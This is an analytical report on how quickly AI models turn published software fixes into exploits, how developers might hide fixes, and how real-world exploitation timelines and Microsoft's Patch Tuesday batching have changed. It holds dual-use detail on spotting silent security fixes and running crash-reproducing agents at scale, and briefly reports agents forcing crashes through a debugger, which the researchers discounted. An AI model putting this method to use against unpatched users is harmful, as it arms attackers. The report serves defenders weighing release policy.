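The 33-month range makes the result slightly less convincing as a measure of speed. The agents could not look up public exploits, but their models may have learned about some of the older flaws in training. Even so, a few days would be short compared with the median delay of 181 days between the Linux fix for the 17 flaws and the update for Pixel phones.

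*“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026), by the company Anyday Security, reports much lower costs. The company says it gave GLM-5.3 the advisory and fix for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, and that the model "exploited" more than 200 of them at a median cost of $25.42. But it counts any flaw that the model used to cause at least a crash, so some of the 200 are proofs of concept. The cost is roughly in line with Anthropic's $120 per Windows crash, given that GLM-5.3 is a cheaper model. Anyday sells access to the results, so its figures deserve more caution than the researchers' figures.

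### Reading the times and costs together

| Test | What the attacker had to break | Did the model have to find the fix? | Exploits | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | JavaScript engine alone | No | 8 from 18 fixes | First in under 1 hour | Not comparable |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Kernel, from an ordinary account | No | 8 from 21 fixes | Slowest about 5.7 hours | About $2,000 each |
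| Ament and colleagues | Complete Firefox browser | Yes | All 6 versions | Fastest 12 hours | About $1,000 per version |
| Shehada and Qian | Android, from an installed app | No, filters chose the fixes | 17 from 152 flaws | Median 14.3 hours | Median $321 |

These costs were calculated differently. The $321 for Android is the median cost of the successful cases, so it excludes what the researchers spent on the 135 flaws that yielded no exploit. Anthropic's $2,000 is the total Windows bill divided by the number of exploits, so it seems to include failures. Epoch AI's $1,000 excludes preparation, which an attacker would pay for once and reuse against every later release.

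The times are more consistent. A strong model given the right fix needed about one to twelve hours to exploit a single component. Attacks on a complete browser or phone took roughly half a day to two days. Human specialists needed weeks. The 28 seconds from 2008 was the time needed to produce a proof of concept in a few favorable cases.

Once a fix ships, an attack built from it stops working on updated machines, and the attacker has to start again with a newer fix. Frequent releases therefore raise the attacker's costs as well as shortening the wait for each fix. At $1,000 per version, keeping up with Firefox would cost about $12,000 a year if Mozilla released monthly and $52,000 if it released weekly. Either sum is small for a criminal group that can steal passwords from many victims. Weekly releases help more by reducing the time an attack is usable. An attacker who needs two days to build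 each attack loses two of every seven days if releases are weekly, but only two of every thirty if they are monthly.

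## Can a fix be hidden by silence or in a large batch?

An attacker who reads a public repository has to find the security fixes before exploiting the flaws they correct, and developers can make the search harder. They can leave security out of the description, hold back the tests, ship the fix among hundreds of other changes, scramble the program files, or keep the fix away from outsiders until the update is ready. Each method has drawbacks for users or developers, so it is worth using only if it slows attackers more than it slows defenders.

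### Saying nothing

Many developers already publish fixes silently. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 832 flaws in Java libraries and classified 361 of the fixes, or 43%, as silent because no public link, bug report or discussion connected them with a flaw. Developers often do this on purpose. According to *Fixseeker* (2025), guidelines on disclosing flaws recommend not mentioning security in the commit message, the note a developer attaches to a change.

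A fix can be public for some time before anyone announces the flaw. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) compared the dates of 4,080 fixes from 682 open-source projects with the earliest announcements they could find. Nearly 70% of the flaws had a public fix before the announcement, and over half had one more than a week before. They explain that open-source projects collect fixes into periodic releases and announce the flaws shortly afterward. An attacker who watches the code can use the time before the announcement to prepare.

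Keeping quiet about a fix achieves little if a public bug report already describes the flaw. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which such reports gave attackers more than 30 days to exploit over half of the flaws.

Silence also keeps users from knowing which updates are urgent. The developers of one program published a fix for CVE-2024-11680 in May 2023, but the flaw did not get a CVE entry until November 2024. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to Agents*, report that most users had not installed the fix by then, and that attackers widely used the flaw to take remote control of servers.

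Hasan and colleagues looked for the same effect in projects that use Java libraries. They compared silent fixes with openly described ones, using only flaws whose fixed version was available before the announcement, so that projects could have updated in time. When the fix was silent, 88% of the updates they observed came after the announcement, compared with 77% when it was openly described. Silence may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups contain different flaws. It also can't matter much to people who update by routine, and most of these projects seem to have done that, since only 12 of 171 sampled updates mentioned the flaw.

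Silence does much less harm when updates arrive automatically. The developers of gVisor, a program that isolates untrusted code from the rest of a computer, tend to fix flaws first and announce them later. In the seven cases that *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) covers, the CVE entry appeared a median of 165 days after the fixed version. Operators who followed the live update channel already had the fix during that time, but those who stayed on an older version had no warning that they should update.

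### What Firefox's records gave away

During about a year of work on Firefox 3, Mozilla's developers added 14,416 ordinary changes and 125 security fixes to the public code. In *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) tested the common assumption that one fix among 116 changes would be hard to find. They searched for the fixes without looking at the code.

Their simplest method relied on Mozilla blocking public access to reports of security flaws. A Firefox commit message usually gave the number of the related bug report. An attacker could look up each number, and if the page was closed to outsiders, the change was a security fix. On 260 of 300 days, this lookup would have identified a fix that users did not yet have. People from Metasploit, a project that builds attack tools, had already used this method, and Mozilla responded by obscuring the messages.

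Barth and colleagues then assumed that Mozilla had hidden the messages perfectly, and used only the remaining details of each change: its author, folder, file types, size and time. They trained a standard machine-learning program on fixes that Mozilla had already announced, then used it to rank the new changes. The details were useful in combination, though none was much use by itself. Over eight months, the top-ranked change was an unreleased security fix on 34% of the days. An attacker who read two changes a day in this order would have known of a flaw with an unreleased fix on 148 of 229 days.

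A change's author was the best single clue that it was a security fix, since only 38 of 516 contributors had written one. But withholding the names would have broken Mozilla's agreement with its contributors, and it would have shortened the attacker's head start by only about eight days.

The result that probably matters most today is that an attacker with no clues, reading two changes a day at random, would still have had 82 days. Users who updated reasonably promptly took 3.4 days on average to install a release. All these figures assume that the attacker recognises a security fix on reading it, which took a specialist in 2011. An attacker who overlooked one fix every day would have had to read about three changes a day to do as well as a careful one reading a single change. Barth and colleagues also did not try to exploit any of the flaws.

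### Why a bigger batch hides so little

Suppose an attacker reads a batch of *n* changes in random order, and *s* of them are security fixes. The fixes divide the ordinary changes into *s* + 1 stretches, including one before the first fix and one after the last. The stretches all have the same average length, so the attacker reads an average of (*n* − *s*)/(*s* + 1) ordinary changes before reaching a fix. Including the fix, that makes (*n* + 1)/(*s* + 1) changes.

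If 5% of the changes are security fixes, a batch of 100 contains 5, and the attacker reads about 17 changes on average to find one. A batch of 1,000 contains 50, and the attacker reads about 20. The larger batch probably took ten times as long to fill, but the attacker has to read only about three more changes.

A fix is harder to find when ordinary changes make up more of the batch. At Firefox 3's proportion, an attacker would read about 100 of 1,000 changes before finding a fix. AI tools that help developers find and repair more flaws probably make fixes harder to hide, because they raise the share of security fixes in each release. Batch size does matter to an attacker who wants the most useful flaw rather than the first one, because they have to read every change.

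An attacker can also start with the smallest changes, since security fixes tend to be small. Li and Paxson found that the median security fix changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and that only 6% of security fixes changed more than 100 lines, compared with 20% of other bug fixes. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), an analysis of over 30,000 kernel changes, also found that fixes stay small. Large new features therefore do little to hide a one-line length check.

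Developers could hide a fix inside a larger change. But other developers would find it hard to review the fix, backport it or withdraw it if it broke something, and attackers could still examine the change piece by piece. *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) describes an existing research tool, MiDas, that judges a change as a whole, by file and by line.

Splitting a fix into several changes hides it better from anyone who reads them one at a time. Developers already do this for ordinary reasons, and 24% of the flaws that Hasan and colleagues studied had fixes in more than one change. *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) presents HARPOON, a tool that uses language models to put such fixes back together, although the models sometimes make mistakes. An attacker can also wait for the release and compare it with the previous one, which shows all the pieces at once.

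### Letting a model pick out the fixes

Han and colleagues tested how well language models can recognise a security fix. They used PatchDB, which contains 12,000 security fixes and 23,000 other changes, and six models, the newest of which was GPT-5 from August 2025. When the models saw only the changed code, they wrongly flagged between 14% and 26% of the ordinary changes. When they worked as agents that could ask for more information before deciding, they wrongly flagged between 10% and 20%. In a third test, the models also received background information and raised somewhat more false alarms. However, that information could include the flaw's CVE number, which an attacker hunting for silent fixes would not have.

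The published scores imply that DeepSeek-R1, the agent with the fewest false alarms, recognised only about 31% of the fixes. GPT-4o, using the code alone, recognised about 53% and wrongly flagged 21% of the ordinary changes. These rates are rough because some of the published scores are slightly inconsistent with each other.

False alarms are a much bigger problem in a real repository than in PatchDB, because security fixes are much rarer there. If they were as common as in Firefox 3, a batch of 1,000 changes would contain about 9. DeepSeek-R1 would flag about 3 of them along with 95 ordinary changes, and GPT-4o would flag about 5 along with 205 ordinary changes. At ten minutes per flagged change, a person would need 16 hours to check DeepSeek-R1's list and 35 hours to check GPT-4o's. For a batch of 5,000 changes, the checking would take two to four working weeks, and many makers would have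 released the update by then.

Li and Paxson had the same difficulty in 2017 when they tried to train a program to recognise security fixes from their commit messages. It was nowhere near accurate enough because the fixes were so rare. Storhaug and colleagues found that tools scored up to 95% higher on a combined measure of accuracy when tested on randomly chosen changes instead of everything in the repository.

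Storhaug and colleagues worked on the easier task of finding the fix for a flaw that already had a CVE entry. Their system used little compute to rank all the changes, then had an AI agent examine only the most likely ones. It found up to 98% of the fixes. A silent fix is therefore unlikely to stay hidden once the software's maker publishes a description of the flaw.

Attackers can spend less effort on false alarms by checking changes in stages. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) reports a search for new flaws in proposed code changes. A language model narrowed about 890 changes to about 80, a more thorough system flagged 19 of those, and the researchers ended up with 12 real flaws, each with a working proof of concept. The same procedure would suit an attacker looking for fixes instead of new flaws. The models that Han and colleagues tested are also old by now. In the October 2026 experiments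 at Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 picked out Firefox's security fixes without help.

### From a Linux fix to a crash

Besides reading a change, a model can try to crash the old version of the program. If it succeeds, the change almost certainly concerned a real flaw. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes K-REPRO, a system that does this for the Linux kernel.

K-REPRO takes one change, builds the Linux kernel as it was just before that change, and starts it in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). An AI agent without internet access then reads the source code, writes a small test program, runs it in the virtual machine, and revises it until the kernel crashes or the agent gives up. Pu and colleagues tested K-REPRO on 100 flaws from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working attacks on Linux, so they knew all 100 were exploitable.

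With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent crashed the kernel with 56 of the 100 flaws. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4.02 on average. Successful attempts averaged $2.49, and failed ones averaged $5.96 because the agent kept trying for longer. Every success came within 34 minutes. A second run on all 100 flaws succeeded with 52, and the two runs together succeeded with 63 different flaws. Pu and colleagues then retried the flaws that had failed both times and gained one more success, for a total of 64. Further repetition added none.

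These crashes seem to be genuine. Pu and colleagues inspected the main model's successes by hand and counted four cases as failures because an agent had tried to force a crash through the debugger. Memorized training data doesn't explain much of the success. The agent succeeded with 59% of the flaws fixed before the model's training data ended and 52% of those fixed later, a difference that could easily be chance. Its main weakness was race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations happen at almost the same moment. It triggered 7 of the 24 race conditions, compared with 49 of the other 76 flaws.

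Pu and colleagues then removed the commit messages and gave the agent only the changed code. Its success rate fell from 56% to 39%. It triggered 6 flaws that it had missed with the messages, but missed 23 that it had triggered with them. Some of that difference is chance, but two identical runs with the messages had differed much more evenly, with 11 flaws triggered only in the first run and 7 only in the second.

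How far the agent's success rate fell without the message depended on how much the message had revealed. For 79 of the flaws, the developer had acknowledged a problem without explaining how to trigger it, and removing the message lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. For another 13, the developer had not mentioned a problem that anyone could trigger, and removing the message made no difference overall. Most Linux developers were therefore giving attackers useful help, although few had explained how to trigger the flaw. But the agent still triggered 6 of the 13 flaws whose messages mentioned no such problem.

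How a fix is written may matter as much as the message that accompanies it. Pu and colleagues studied 13 flaws that the agent never managed to trigger, and found that it had misunderstood the cause of 8. In one case, the changed code suggested that the flaw affected one kind of object in the kernel's memory, but the real attack corrupted a related object that did not appear in the fix. Developers could in theory write misleading fixes on purpose, but these would also mislead the next developer to work on the code.

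### The price of a thousand changes

An attacker who doesn't try to pick out the fixes could run K-REPRO on all 1,000 changes in a batch for about $4,000, at $4.02 per change. With 100 attempts running in parallel, this would take a little over three hours.

This estimate assumes that an ordinary change costs as much to test as a security fix. An agent might dismiss a new menu color in seconds, which would make the batch cost much less. But K-REPRO's agent is instructed to keep trying until it triggers the flaw, and an ordinary change fixes no flaw for it to trigger. If every change costs as much as a failed attempt, testing the batch costs about $6,000 and takes nearly five hours. The estimate also assumes that each fix is a single change, that the attacker can run 100 virtual machines, and that other programs are about as hard to crash as Linux. It leaves out the cost of those machines,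 but the attacker doesn't need to build a new kernel for every change, because the last release still contains nearly all the flaws that the batch repairs.

If 50 of the 1,000 changes fix flaws like those in kernelCTF, the attacker gets about 28 crashes, or 20 if the developers have removed the messages. If only 9 do, the attacker gets 5 crashes, or about 3 without the messages. Actual numbers would probably be lower, since many security fixes repair flaws that nobody can exploit. The attacker must then turn a crash into an exploit, which cost another $300 to $2,000 or so in the Android and Windows tests.

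Testing only the likely fixes makes the search cheaper but less complete. If the attacker tests only the 98 changes that an agent like DeepSeek-R1 would flag, the cost drops below $600, nearly all of it spent on false alarms, and the attacker misses about 6 of the 9 fixes. A careful attacker would therefore rather pay to test the whole batch, though others may need only a single flaw.

A batch of 10,000 changes would cost $40,000 to $60,000 to test in full, which might put off a small criminal group. But if a software maker collects changes for ten times as long to raise this cost, its users also wait ten times as long for the fixes. Models have also improved since GPT-5.1, so an attacker could probably now find more crashes for the same money.

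### Scrambling the program files

The maker of a closed-source program can also make its binaries harder to compare. If the maker scrambles the whole program's layout for each release, a comparison tool lists thousands of functions as different when only a few have changed. This would disrupt an early step in the Windows tests, where Mythos Preview started with a list of the functions that differed.

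It is hard to say how much scrambling slows attackers. The maker can change what the code looks like but not what it does, and attackers can compare behavior. Li and Paxson mention a method, published in 2017, that identifies security fixes in binaries from traces of the program's execution. Scrambling also makes updates larger. A maker normally sends only the parts of a program that have changed, so if every part changes, users have to download the whole program each time. Security companies that compare binaries to detect attacks would also have more work.

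### Keeping the fix private until release

Barth and colleagues concluded that Mozilla should stop trying to disguise its fixes. They recommended putting each fix into a private copy of the code, letting trusted testers try it, and adding it to the public code on the day the update ships. An open-source program's patch gap would then no longer include the wait for a release. For Ana's photo viewer, the gap would fall from 24 days to 10.

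Keeping fixes private reduces testing, however. Fixes in Firefox's public code reach volunteers who run the newest version every day, and they often notice a fault before it reaches other users. Li and Paxson estimated that about 5% of security fixes broke something and about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely, and most of those fixes had been public before anyone announced the flaw. These shares could be higher if fewer people test each fix. Inviting more testers would help but would also make it easier for an attacker to join them.

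While a finished fix waits for release, somebody else may discover the flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, the risk during a four-week wait is under half a percent. But the estimate describes a time when finding flaws was slow work for specialists, and *SoK* reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. GLM-5.3's repeated rediscovery of the same unpublished Firefox flaw suggests that secret flaws are now more likely to be rediscovered. A short release interval limits this risk and leaves less time for the private copy to diverge from the public one.

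A fix can stay private only until release day, when many open-source licences require the maker to publish the code. Barth and colleagues therefore also advised updating all users as quickly as possible. Mozilla did not adopt their main proposal, and the Epoch AI attacks depended on fixes that Mozilla had published before releasing them to users.

### Sending the update before the key

To keep a fix secret past release day, Brumley and colleagues proposed encrypting the update and publishing the key only after most machines had downloaded it, which took about a day in 2008. For programs like Chrome, the longer wait is now for users to restart, which they would still have to do after the key was published.

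Encrypting updates also conflicts with a staged rollout, because the first machines to run the new version need the key, and anyone who controls one of them can read the fix. It would help most with Windows flaws that a model can exploit within hours, on machines that can install the update as soon as the key arrives.

### Where a small delay still helps

| Method | Effect on an attacker | Cost to defenders |
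|---|---|---|
| Silent commit message | K-REPRO's success fell from 56% to 39% | Users can't tell which updates are urgent |
| Holding back the test | Small: Mythos Preview crashed Firefox's engine with 14 of 18 fixes without it | Developers must remember to add the test later |
| Mixing with 1,000 other changes | About $4,000 to $6,000 and a few hours | Fixes wait while the batch fills |
| Scrambled binaries | Extra work, of unknown size | Larger downloads |
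| Private until release | Removes the release wait | Less testing before release |
| Encrypted update | Up to about a day | The fix waits on the user's disk |

Keeping the fix private is the only reliable way to take days or weeks away from an attacker. If the message doesn't mention the fix, or the fix ships in a large batch, a capable attacker will spend some money and make some failed attempts. Either method hides the fix much better from administrators, who mostly rely on announcements and don't read the code.

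There is still a case for easy ways of hiding a fix, especially when releases are frequent. Suppose an attacker needs two days to build an attack from a fix that lands just after a release, and hiding the fix adds a third day. With weekly releases, the attack is usable for four days instead of five, a reduction of 20%. With a 30-day interval, it is usable for 27 days instead of 28, a reduction of only about 4%. Collecting changes into large batches to hide fixes lengthens the interval between releases, which makes hiding them less useful.

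Small obstacles may also stop attackers who are less capable than the researchers. Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of public records and found that the time from disclosure to attack had not shifted noticeably by 2026, despite what models could do in tests. If many attackers still work from published descriptions and ready-made exploits, a commit message that doesn't mention security hides a fix from them until the announcement. The maker can limit the harm this does to administrators by marking the release as urgent on the day it ships, without saying which change is the reason.

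## Do real attackers wait for the fix?

The laboratory tests show how quickly an attacker could use a published fix. Records of real attacks show that many attackers don't need one, because they learn of the flaw some other way before the software's maker repairs it.

### Two slow attacks

The first attackers in the WannaCry and Citrix Bleed cases did not learn about the flaws from their fixes, although both cases are common examples of how much time defenders had before AI. Microsoft published the fix that would have stopped WannaCry on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a stolen exploit for the flaw. Most experts trace the exploit to the US National Security Agency. WannaCry used it on 12 May, so the 59 days between the fix and the attack measure how long the victims had gone without the update, not how long it took to write an exploit.

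Google's security firm Mandiant found that attackers had been using the Citrix Bleed flaw since late August 2023, about six weeks before Citrix published a fix on 10 October. A public exploit followed about two weeks after the fix, making the attack available to many more people.

### From 63 days to minus seven

Mandiant publishes a yearly average time to exploit, which measures something different from the laboratory tests. It counts the days from the maker's release of a patch to the first known attack, and the count is negative when the attack comes first. The average was 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and five days in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. A later Help Net Security article, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), gives 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for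 2025.

Mandiant's average of −7 days mostly measures how many flaws are zero-days and how early attackers find them. It would hardly move if attackers became twice as fast at reading fixes. Suppose attackers use ten flaws, seven of them 13 days before the fix and three of them 7 days after it. The average is −7, although none of the flaws was used a week before its fix. If AI then halved the delay for the last three, the average would fall by only about one day, to −8.

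The starting point of the series, an average of 63 days, is also shaky. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) analysed 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant. Attackers had used 58% of them before a patch existed, so the typical flaw in that period was already a zero-day. A few very late attacks can explain the much higher average. One of the flaws dates from 2010, and the first known attack on it came in 2019. If Mandiant kept it in the average, that flaw alone would add about 50 days.

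The other 42%, about 25 flaws, are more relevant to release intervals because the attacks came after the patch. Attackers exploited about 7 of these flaws within a week, 9 more within a month and the other 9 later, judging by the published percentages. Xiao and colleagues cite the analysis as showing that 16 of 25 took a month or more, but the percentages imply that 16 took less than a month. Attackers were fairly quick even then, and they exploited two within hours of the patch.

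For a zero-day, the release interval matters only because it affects how soon the fix reaches users. Hiding the fix in a large batch does not stop an attacker who already has an exploit. If the maker knows about the attacks, it will usually ship an emergency update. A short interval helps most when the maker has fixed the flaw without knowing that somebody is already using it, because that fix would otherwise wait for the next planned release.

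We also can't learn much about browsers from Mandiant's average. Charrier and colleagues found that less than 10% of the zero-days attackers used in 2025 were in browsers, while 48% were in business software and equipment. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often that year were all zero-days in business servers reachable over the internet.

### Attackers who arrive after the fix

Mandiant measures the time until the first attack, but other attackers often follow. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more used it afterward. North Korean hackers were using a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player by September 2017, Russian hackers began using it within eight days of its disclosure, and criminal groups followed within about a month.

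These later groups probably learned from the patch, the announcement or a published exploit, so a shorter patch gap would protect people from them. They also seem to be getting faster. Charrier and colleagues report that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread use by several groups is shrinking, particularly among hackers linked to China, who appear to share exploits among themselves.

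Attacks still take a while to spread. Mandiant studied 41 n-days from 2023 and found that attackers were most likely to start using a flaw within a month of the patch, and that nearly all the flaws had been used within six months. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, an older study, found that attacks took about two and a half months to reach half their eventual peak across the organisations it followed. A company that installs an update a week late is therefore exposed to the first attacks but avoids most of the later ones.

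Some attackers still target flaws years after they are disclosed. Among the five flaws that appeared most often in Microsoft's attack detections, one disclosed in 2020 accounted for 58% of the detections. Changing how often software is released doesn't protect people who haven't installed a six-year-old fix.

### What the other figures count

In October 2026, Microsoft reported a median of well under 24 hours between the discovery of a flaw "in the wild" and its weaponisation, according to DIGIT's *Microsoft reveals how quickly AI is weaponising vulnerabilities* (2026). That interval starts at discovery, which may come before any fix exists, so it doesn't measure how long attackers need after a fix.

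Suppose somebody discovers the photo viewer's flaw on the morning of 1 March, a criminal uses it in an attack that evening, and the maker releases a fix on 8 March. Microsoft's measure gives a time of less than a day, and Mandiant's gives −7 days. The time taken to turn the fix into an exploit is undefined, because the attacker never used the fix.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest result |
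|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Model receives or can read the fix | Working exploit | About an hour to two days |
| Mandiant | Maker releases the patch | First known attack | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Discovery in the wild | Weaponisation | Median well under 24 hours in 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Entry in the US catalogue | Median fell in 2025 |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) records flaws that attackers have definitely used in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that flaws were added sooner after publication in 2025 than in 2024. Attacks may have become faster, but victims may also have reported them sooner or officials may have confirmed them more quickly. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, warned in July 2026 that defenders of widely used internet-facing products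 have less and less time to wait for such confirmation (Axios, *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026).

The best-known figure of 2026 comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw, more than with any other method, while the share that began with stolen passwords fell to 13%. A breach here means a confirmed disclosure of data to an outsider, and the percentage excludes breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. The 31% shows that flaws matter a great deal to attackers, but Verizon's summary doesn't give the number of zero-days among them, so we can't tell how many victims an earlier update would have saved.

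Data from other companies rank flaws differently among the ways attackers get in. Exploits began 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and had been the most common way in for six years running. Microsoft's security staff more often saw attackers get in by persuading somebody to run a harmful program (30%) or by using a valid account (20%) than by exploiting a flaw. Each company sees its own customers, and Mandiant's are mostly organisations that have suffered a targeted attack.

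### Most flaws never see an attack

These measures of speed cover only flaws that somebody attacked or weaponised, and most flaws are in neither group. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure* describes 473 flaws disclosed in 2019 with evidence of attacks. The CVE catalogue gained roughly 17,000 entries that year, so these were under 3% of the total. Only 6% of the 473, or about 28 flaws, were seen in attacks on more than 1% of organisations.

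In 2025, Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks, up from 71 in 2024. These were less than 0.4% of the more than 40,000 entries of all kinds added to the catalogue in 2025. The true share is certainly higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and others will come later, but it is still small.

This supports administrators who delay updates to test them, because nearly every fix they postpone closes a flaw that nobody would have attacked. If they could tell which flaws attackers would use, they could install those fixes at once and take their time over the others.

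Defenders mostly can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will use. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023, 58% of those with media coverage had no known attacks, and the same was true of 72% of those with a public proof of concept or exploit. Microsoft's own ratings also did badly in the June tests of Mythos Preview. Most updates install every fix at once anyway. If attackers use 0.4% of flaws, a batch of 300 fixes covers about one that they will use, and the only way to be sure of closing it is to install the whole batch.

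It is less clear whether AI will increase the share by making exploits easier to write. Attackers probably ignored many flaws because an expert had to spend weeks on each one, and AI reduces that work. But the 72% had public code to start from, and as far as anyone knows, attackers still didn't exploit them. Some of that code only triggered a crash, so AI could make those flaws more attractive. For the others, the exploit was already available, so attackers had some other reason not to use it. Perhaps the software was rare, or using a stolen password was easier.

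Two flaws from 2023 show how much the difficulty of an attack used to affect its timing. Attackers quickly began using a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was available, and they could automate the attack. They took much longer to use a flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite immediate attention and public exploits, because they had to get past several layers of protection. AI models that can get past such protections would remove much of this difference.

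### Log4Shell: the fix was public first

Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in Log4j, is the best-known case in which attackers could have read an open-source fix before its release. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record what they do.

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November. According to a timeline by the security company Snyk, Apache began working on a fixed version on 29 November and merged all the fixes into its main code by 5 December. On 9 December, somebody posted a proof of concept on Twitter (TechTarget, 2021), and the fixed version became generally available at about the same time. Anyone watching the code could have read the finished fix about four days before most users heard of the flaw.

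The first attacks came even earlier. The internet company Cloudflare traced limited testing of the flaw to 1 December, and Cisco's researchers saw attacks on 2 December, according to The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021). The fixes had not yet been merged, so the attackers can't have learned of the flaw from the finished fix. They might have noticed the work in progress, since Apache develops Log4j in public, but they could equally have heard about the private report or found the flaw themselves.

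Mass attacks on Log4Shell began only after the proof of concept appeared. Cloudflare saw the first attempt nine minutes after disclosure, according to its *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion*. A public but unreleased fix preceded the wave of attacks, but there is no evidence that it caused them.

If Apache had released the fix on 5 December, users would have had four days to update before the wave of attacks, but many would probably not have done so. Of the Snyk customers that had the flaw, 60% had it because another component had brought in Log4j, so they may not have known they were running it.

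### How much of the change is due to AI?

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average, from 63 days to five, happened between 2018 and 2023, before AI models could write exploits. Help Net Security suggests that better detection of zero-days may have contributed. Very fast attacks also happened before then. Attackers targeted one flaw within hours of its patch in 2018, and tried Log4Shell nine minutes after it became public.

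Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) concludes that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most intrusions to human and systemic failures. Verizon found that attackers used AI widely, but mostly to build well-known kinds of tools. The median group researched or used AI for 15 techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one known example.

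Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, goes further, saying that AI has cut attack times from months to hours. But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to organisations falling behind on updates than to AI. Their explanation fits the data better, since organisations had 50% more flaws from the US catalogue to patch than a year earlier and fully fixed a smaller share of them.

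Some evidence, most of it from 2026, points the other way. Microsoft says that over six months it watched attackers go from using AI as an assistant to letting it direct and sometimes carry out parts of an attack, although fully autonomous attacks are not yet normal. The security firm Dream saw one attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and aim it at government customers. That is about as fast as the models work in the laboratory, but Axios, which reported the case, doesn't say whether the attacker used AI. The automated framework that Google found in November is more direct evidence that somebody wants to do this at scale.

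The cautious reports also cover an earlier period. Verizon's data end on 31 October 2025 and Mandiant's on 31 December, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and well before anybody could download GLM-5.3. They found that AI had changed little by then, which is consistent with a large change since. However, the records that Lbath and colleagues compared extend into 2026 and show no clear acceleration.

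If AI is speeding up attacks on published fixes, we should see it first where exploits used to be hardest to write. Attackers would exploit flaws like Fortinet's within days instead of after a long delay, and they would more often strike soon after a patch even when nobody had published an exploit. Either change will barely show in averages that mix zero-days with n-days. Verizon's next edition should cover the twelve months to October 2026, so it will include only the first few months after GLM-5.3 became available.

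## Why did Microsoft batch its fixes monthly, and how has the batch held up?

Since October 2003, Microsoft has released most of its security fixes on one planned day a month, which administrators call Patch Tuesday. It chose the long interval to help the people who install updates, at a time when only an expert could turn a fix into an exploit. In the second half of 2026 the monthly batch grew from about 200 fixes to more than 1,000, and by then AI models could turn some Windows fixes into exploits within hours.

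### How fixes came to wait for Tuesday

Microsoft at first shipped each fix when it was ready and later moved to weekly releases, according to its *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023). Administrators couldn't rely on the weekly Wednesday date, because Microsoft often skipped weeks when it had no fixes and released urgent ones on other days (Bekker, *Microsoft Puts Out First Monthly Security Bulletin*, 2003).

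Microsoft began batching its fixes monthly because the people installing them could not keep up. Livingston (2003), in *Microsofts Patch-A-Month Club*, counted 72 security updates in 2002, almost one every five days. When the Slammer worm spread from machine to machine in January 2003, about 200,000 database systems, including some of Microsoft's own servers, still lacked a fix released six months earlier. Livingston blamed burnout for the failure to install it.

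Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, announced monthly releases on 9 October 2003. He said customers felt they had to "drop everything and deploy every patch at all times", according to InternetNews' *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches*. Microsoft (2003) promised administrators more predictability and less work. It also argued that a month between releases would leave customers time to test, and that they could install several fixes with a single restart. Ten years later, Childs (2013), then a manager at Microsoft, wrote in *10 Years of Update Tuesdays* that the timing of patches had been customers' number one request.

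The first batch, with seven fixes, came out on Wednesday 15 October, and Microsoft moved to the second Tuesday of each month starting in November. It kept the right to release a critical fix early if customers faced immediate risk from "viruses, worms, attacks or other malicious activities". Livingston took this to mean that a fix would come early only if attackers were obviously using the flaw already. Microsoft has made such exceptions for threats like the Conficker worm, according to its *Reflecting on 20 years of Windows Patch Tuesday* (2023).

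For the first 13 years, administrators could refuse a single patch that caused trouble. Microsoft ended this for Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and the matching server versions from October 2016, complaining that machines had ended up with many different combinations of patches (Microsoft, 2016). The new Monthly Rollup contained the current month's fixes and those of earlier months, so a machine needed only the latest one. Companies could instead choose a package with only that month's security fixes, but they had to install all of them.

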